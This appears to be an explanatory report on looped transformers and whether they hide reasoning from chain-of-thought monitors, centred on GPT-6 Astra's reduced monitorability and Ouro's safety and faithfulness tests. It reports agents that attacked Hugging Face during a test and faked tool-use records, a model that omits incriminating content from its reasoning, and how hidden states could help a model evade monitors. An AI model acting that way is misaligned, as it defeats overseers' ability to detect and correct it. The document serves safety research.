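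The Microsoft researchers got mixed results on Qwen3 models. At 8B, their best setting significantly improved scores on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, but generation took about 1.7 times as long. Changes at 1.7B and 14B were small and mostly insignificant. At 32B, scores rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points on all six tasks, but the evaluation took 2.9 times as long. On MATH500, looping the 8B model added less than a point and took 1.7 times as long, while taking a majority vote over several answers or switching to the 14B model added four to five points.

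Both groups also found that some scores rose even though the model had not improved. Looping made the 125B model more likely to open its reply with an answer letter, which raised the probability of every letter, right or wrong. On Qwen3-1.7B, the best loop found in a search for low perplexity cut perplexity by 17%, but making the original model less confident cut it by 27%. The loop had mostly reduced overconfidence, and it lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 68.2% to 59.2%.

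Whether a model can be looped without having been trained that way may depend on how it was trained. *From Growing to Looping* studies models that start shallow and are deepened during training by duplicating their middle layers. Looping the middle layers of such a model at inference improved accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks by up to a factor of two, although the model had never been trained with a loop. Its neighbouring blocks began as copies of one another, so the middle layers had already learned to process output much like their own.

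## Does looping hide a model's reasoning?

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and people and automated monitors can check that text for signs of cheating or unauthorised actions. The computation inside a loop stays in the model's hidden states, so they can't read it in the same way. AI researchers often call this kind of reasoning "neuralese". If loops let a model work out more before each token, it may write less, leaving monitors less text to check.

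The concern drew wide attention in September 2026, after a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses loops. A model that loops a few times per token hides no more consecutive steps than a deeper standard model would. But adding loops to a finished model is easier than adding layers, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

### How far can a model compute without writing?

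Every transformer does hidden computation between one written token and the next. A standard model with 100 layers runs them in order, writes a token and starts again at the first layer with that token as its new input. Attention also carries hidden information from earlier tokens to later ones, but only from lower layers to higher layers. At layer 50, a token can read only what earlier tokens had reached after 49 layers. A chain of hidden steps therefore ends after 100 layers, even if it crosses many tokens. To continue the chain, the model has to pass information through the text it writes.

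The table applies this reasoning to five designs. It counts the longest chain of layer steps that never passes through a written token.

| Design | Within one token | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, run once | 100 | 100 |
| 200 layers, run once | 200 | 200 |
| 100 layers, looped twice | 200 | 200 |
| 100 layers, looped 20 times | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 layers, with the final vector passed to the next token | 100 | 100,000 |

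Running 100 layers twice hides no more sequential steps than running 200 ordinary layers once, and AI companies have added layers for years without causing this kind of alarm. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay from the day after the news report, makes the same point by comparing 32 layers looped twice with 64 layers run once. Its author suspects that the looped version would be slightly easier to monitor, since repeating the weights limits what the model can compute.

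In the last row's design, however, each token receives the vector that the model computed for the previous one, so a hidden chain of reasoning can continue for as long as the text does, and the written words don't have to contain any of it. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure based on how many steps a model can take between points where its computation passes through natural language. This measure separates today's designs, even when heavily scaled up, from "full-bandwidth" transformers, which can carry unreadable state through a whole text.

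The way a looped model stores keys and values can also remove the limit on the length of its hidden reasoning. With a separate cache for each loop, the longest hidden chain in Ouro-1.4B is 96 steps (four loops of 24 layers). One of the memory-saving methods described earlier makes every loop read the last loop's cache. The first loop at a new token can then read what earlier tokens produced in their fourth loop, so a hidden chain can grow by up to 72 steps with every token. Sharing the first loop's cache instead, as ByteDance's Parallel Loop Transformer does, keeps the limit. The loop count alone therefore doesn't establish how long a model's hidden reasoning can be, though it is unknown whether a model would learn to use the longer path.

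### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main passages. A person with knowledge of Astra's development told the reporter that the technique improved the model's performance and makes models reveal less of their thinking. According to the article, this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra, and the concern was that developers would take the technique further. The article also described Astra's method as similar to Huginn's.

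About four hours later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that the depth of the computation graph (the number of steps that have to happen one after another) in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse, for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture.

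OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The overview does not mention looping.

OpenAI has therefore confirmed both the limit on depth and the loss of monitorability. The claim that Astra loops comes from The Information's source, and Pachocki's reply neither confirms nor denies it. However, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. None of these statements gives a number of layers or loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four loops, assuming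 that the stack itself has fewer layers than GPT-4's.

Some of the coverage overstated the change. Astra and Ouro's Thinking models still write a chain of thought, but Kahn says that a looped transformer's only natural-language output is its final answer. He also says that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, a far larger saving than any in the compute-matched studies of language models discussed earlier.

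### Why some researchers remain worried

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote before the release that Astra's reported design might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He welcomed Pachocki's figure, but pointed out that it would also be true of a model with a depth "dial" that is currently set low. OpenAI might be able to raise the number of loops immediately, or after a little fine-tuning. A standard model has no dial, because its depth is fixed before training and every added layer makes training more expensive. A company can train a looped model with few loops and try more later, as Huginn's developers did.

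Results from published models make hidden reasoning less worrying in the short run. Parcae gained little from running more loops than it averaged in training, Ouro got worse after four loops, and two loops were usually the best choice when compute was limited. Each extra loop also increases the compute needed for every token, so a company with a fixed amount of compute has to give up some written reasoning to run more loops. However, these models are far smaller than Astra, and a model trained to use many loops from the start might benefit more from them.

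Other critics worry more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and asked him to lead work on an industry standard. Kahn found that several safety experts shared this fear. Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, first called the report very bad if true. After Pachocki's reply, Larsen called the change only a minor increase in hidden depth, but still urged companies not to go further without better tools for reading models.

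A standard would need a definition, and the proposals differ. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* argues for banning any recurrence outside natural language rather than limiting the number of hidden steps. Read strictly, this ban would rule out a model that loops even twice but allow a standard model of the same depth. A limit on hidden steps would treat the two models alike, but companies could keep asking for it to be raised.

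It is also hard to say where to set a threshold. The safety researcher Fabien Roger once proposed that a model relies mainly on text if no chain of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses the text. By his count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so GPT-3 could loop 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objects that experts on circuit complexity (the theory of what computations of limited depth can do) think a limit is informative only if it is very low. On this view, a limit in the hundreds guarantees almost nothing. His objection would also apply to deep standard models.

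A model may also need little hidden reasoning to do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and investigators relied on the agents' chains of thought to reconstruct what had happened. The agents had also faked some of the records of their tool use. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a model that can do this only needs its hidden states to work out how to fake the records, because it can then do the rest of its reasoning where no monitor looks. The author thinks twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a robust strategy of this kind, but 10 or 20 times might be enough.

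### Did looping make Astra harder to monitor?

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), shorter and less informative chains of thought account for most of the decline in monitorability in tests where nobody asked the model to evade a monitor. When Astra writes more, its monitorability mostly recovers, though it remains lower on a few tests. Explaining the decline therefore largely requires explaining why Astra writes less.

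Sebastian Raschka, who wrote the textbook *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)*, takes up this question in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese summary and translation, he concludes that stronger models write less reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, not because of looping. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody has called Sol less interpretable for using fewer. He accepts that Astra's monitorability fell, but sees no evidence that looping caused it.

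OpenAI's researchers agree. Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring there, attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. He reports that Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Because an architecture normally stays the same during that training, this is some evidence against looping as the main cause of the greater control. It is weaker evidence about why the chains of thought are shorter.

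The most suggestive evidence on the other side comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra before its release. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found that Astra, without writing any reasoning, had a 50% chance of solving competition maths problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. Loops provide more computation before the first written token, and the small looped models described earlier gained most on tasks that required an immediate answer.

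*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that general progress would have brought Astra to only 5 to 9 minutes, so something else must have changed. It lists looping as one possible cause, along with changes in training methods and accidental pressure on the chain of thought. AISI cautions that the 30.9-minute figure may be inflated because some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

A rough calculation shows that a modest increase in depth could matter this much. Experiments on models with published weights suggest that this time doubles with each 1.3-fold increase in layers, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, whose author took part in them. The rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is 3.1 doublings, which would correspond to about 2.3 times as many layers. Pachocki's statement is consistent with such a difference. If it also covers Sol, Sol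 could have half GPT-4's depth and Astra twice GPT-4's, making Astra four times as deep as Sol.

However, the calculation can't show that looping caused the rise. The author warns that the experiments had several confounders, and that deeper models often differ from shallower ones in other ways. The rule also applies to distinct layers, and the scaling laws suggest that a repeated layer is worth less than a new one.

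Some evidence suggests that loops can replace written reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped model can carry out the steps of a chain of thought internally, and Z.ai reports that looping made GLM-5.4's written reasoning somewhat shorter. Neither result shows whether a monitor would detect less misbehaviour. A direct test would compare a looped model with an equally accurate standard model trained on the same data, and count how often a monitor detects misbehaviour in each. OpenAI could also run Astra with fewer loops and see whether it writes out more of its reasoning. Nobody appears to have published either test, so the link between looping and Astra's lower monitorability is plausible but unproven.

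### Does looping make Ouro safer?

Ouro's developers, Zhu and colleagues, present looping as an advantage for safety. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. For both model sizes, answers became safer as the number of loops rose from one to eight. At four loops, the harmfulness rate was 0.9% for the 1.4B Thinking model, 0.3% for the 2.6B Thinking model and 0.9% for a Qwen3-4B Thinking model. These rates correspond to three, one and three answers out of 330, so the differences are too small to distinguish the models.

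To see why the extra loops helped, the team gave the 1.4B model 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions that all begin with "How to". The hidden states at the last token of each question separated into two groups, harmful and harmless, that moved further apart with each loop. Most of the unsafe answers came from questions near the boundary between the groups. The model apparently needs several passes to recognise some requests as harmful.

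Up to four loops, the drop in Ouro's harmfulness scores may simply be part of its general improvement with more loops. The further drop from five to eight loops needs another explanation, because MMLU scores fall slightly over that range. The model may still be getting better at recognising harmful requests, or its answers may be getting less useful, which would also lower a harmfulness score. The tests don't separate these two explanations, and they include no standard model with the same compute and training data. They also measure how Ouro responds to harmful requests, which has little to do with whether anyone can read its reasoning.

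### Are the loops a faithful record of its reasoning?

An explanation is faithful if it helped produce the answer, rather than being made up afterwards to justify it. Written chains of thought are often unfaithful. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal values of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and it predicted the model's eventual answers almost perfectly. They conclude that the written reasoning hardly affected the answers.

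In a related test, Ouro-1.4B had to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, which is often ambiguous. A probe on the hidden state at the end of each loop predicted that loop's answer well, but a probe on the hidden state at the end of the previous loop did not, so each loop could still change the answer.

The model's answers often changed between the second and fourth loops. On 1,000 pairs of questions, the second and third loops gave the same answer 551 times, and the second and fourth 361 times. From the fourth loop on, consecutive loops gave almost entirely the same answers. The Ouro team argues that a model that had already fixed its answer would not change it this way, and calls the process faithful.

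The low agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Each question has only two possible answers, so two loops that picked yes or no with equal probability would agree about 500 times. The second and fourth loops agreed only 361 times, so they tend towards opposite answers. That could happen if one loop mostly outputs yes and the other mostly outputs no, without either processing the questions more thoroughly.

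Even a perfect result would show only that the hidden states produce the answer, which is true of every transformer. The early layers of a standard model also lead to its output, even though they may point to a different answer from the final one. The Ouro team acknowledges that it couldn't intervene in the hidden reasoning and used changes between loops as a substitute.

Agreement between loops would not explain the model's answer either. If all four loops predict "yes", a monitor learns that the answer formed early, and if the third loop changes it to "no", the monitor learns when it changed. The monitor does not learn the reason, such as which words in the two questions the model compared. A written chain of thought may be unfaithful, but it contains claims that someone can check against the model's actions.

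Zhu and colleagues also propose using the early predictions for safety screening. An early loop would draft the next few tokens, a safety filter would screen them, and the last loop would check them before the user saw anything. The researchers describe the early predictions as strongly aligned with the final one, which is hard to reconcile with 361 agreements in 1,000. The loops probably agree much more often on ordinary text, because many tokens are easy to predict. But a filter matters most in ambiguous cases, and it would also have to screen the replacement whenever the last loop rejected a drafted token.

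### What can researchers read after each loop?

The best evidence that people can follow a looped model's hidden reasoning comes from small models trained on invented facts. When Massoli and colleagues replaced one decoded entity in a chain of facts, the final answer changed. This goes further than the Ouro test because it shows that the decoded steps affect the result.

But the researchers had built the questions themselves, so they knew which entities to check for in the hidden states. A monitor watching an AI agent doesn't have a list of the thoughts the agent might have, and a probe trained to detect one kind of plan may miss another. Someone reading a chain of thought can notice something unexpected without such a list.

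Training also affects how much of a model's reasoning can be decoded. A model trained to predict the next word after every loop, as Ouro was, is easier to inspect than one trained only on its final output, because each loop produces a readable prediction. But that prediction reveals only a small part of what the hidden state contains.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* found that the loops seem to repeat similar work rather than divide a task into separate stages. The Ouro probe results are consistent with this, since the probes' accuracy rises quickly within a loop, partly drops at the start of the next and then rises again.

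Repetition could make looped models easier to study, because a tool that works on one loop may also work on the next. If the hidden states settle into a fixed cycle, that would limit how much new reasoning later loops can add. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Ouro's answers may be converging in this way after the fourth loop, but they also offer the simpler explanation that the model never learned to use more than four loops. If so, a model trained with many loops might not settle so early.

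A monitor might also watch signals that a looped model already produces, such as the output of its exit gate. But the gate of Ouro-2.6B hardly responded to added noise in the tests described earlier, so it would probably be a poor warning signal. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations, according to the system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Such monitors would be useful for standard models too, but they would matter more for looped models as more loops replaced written text.
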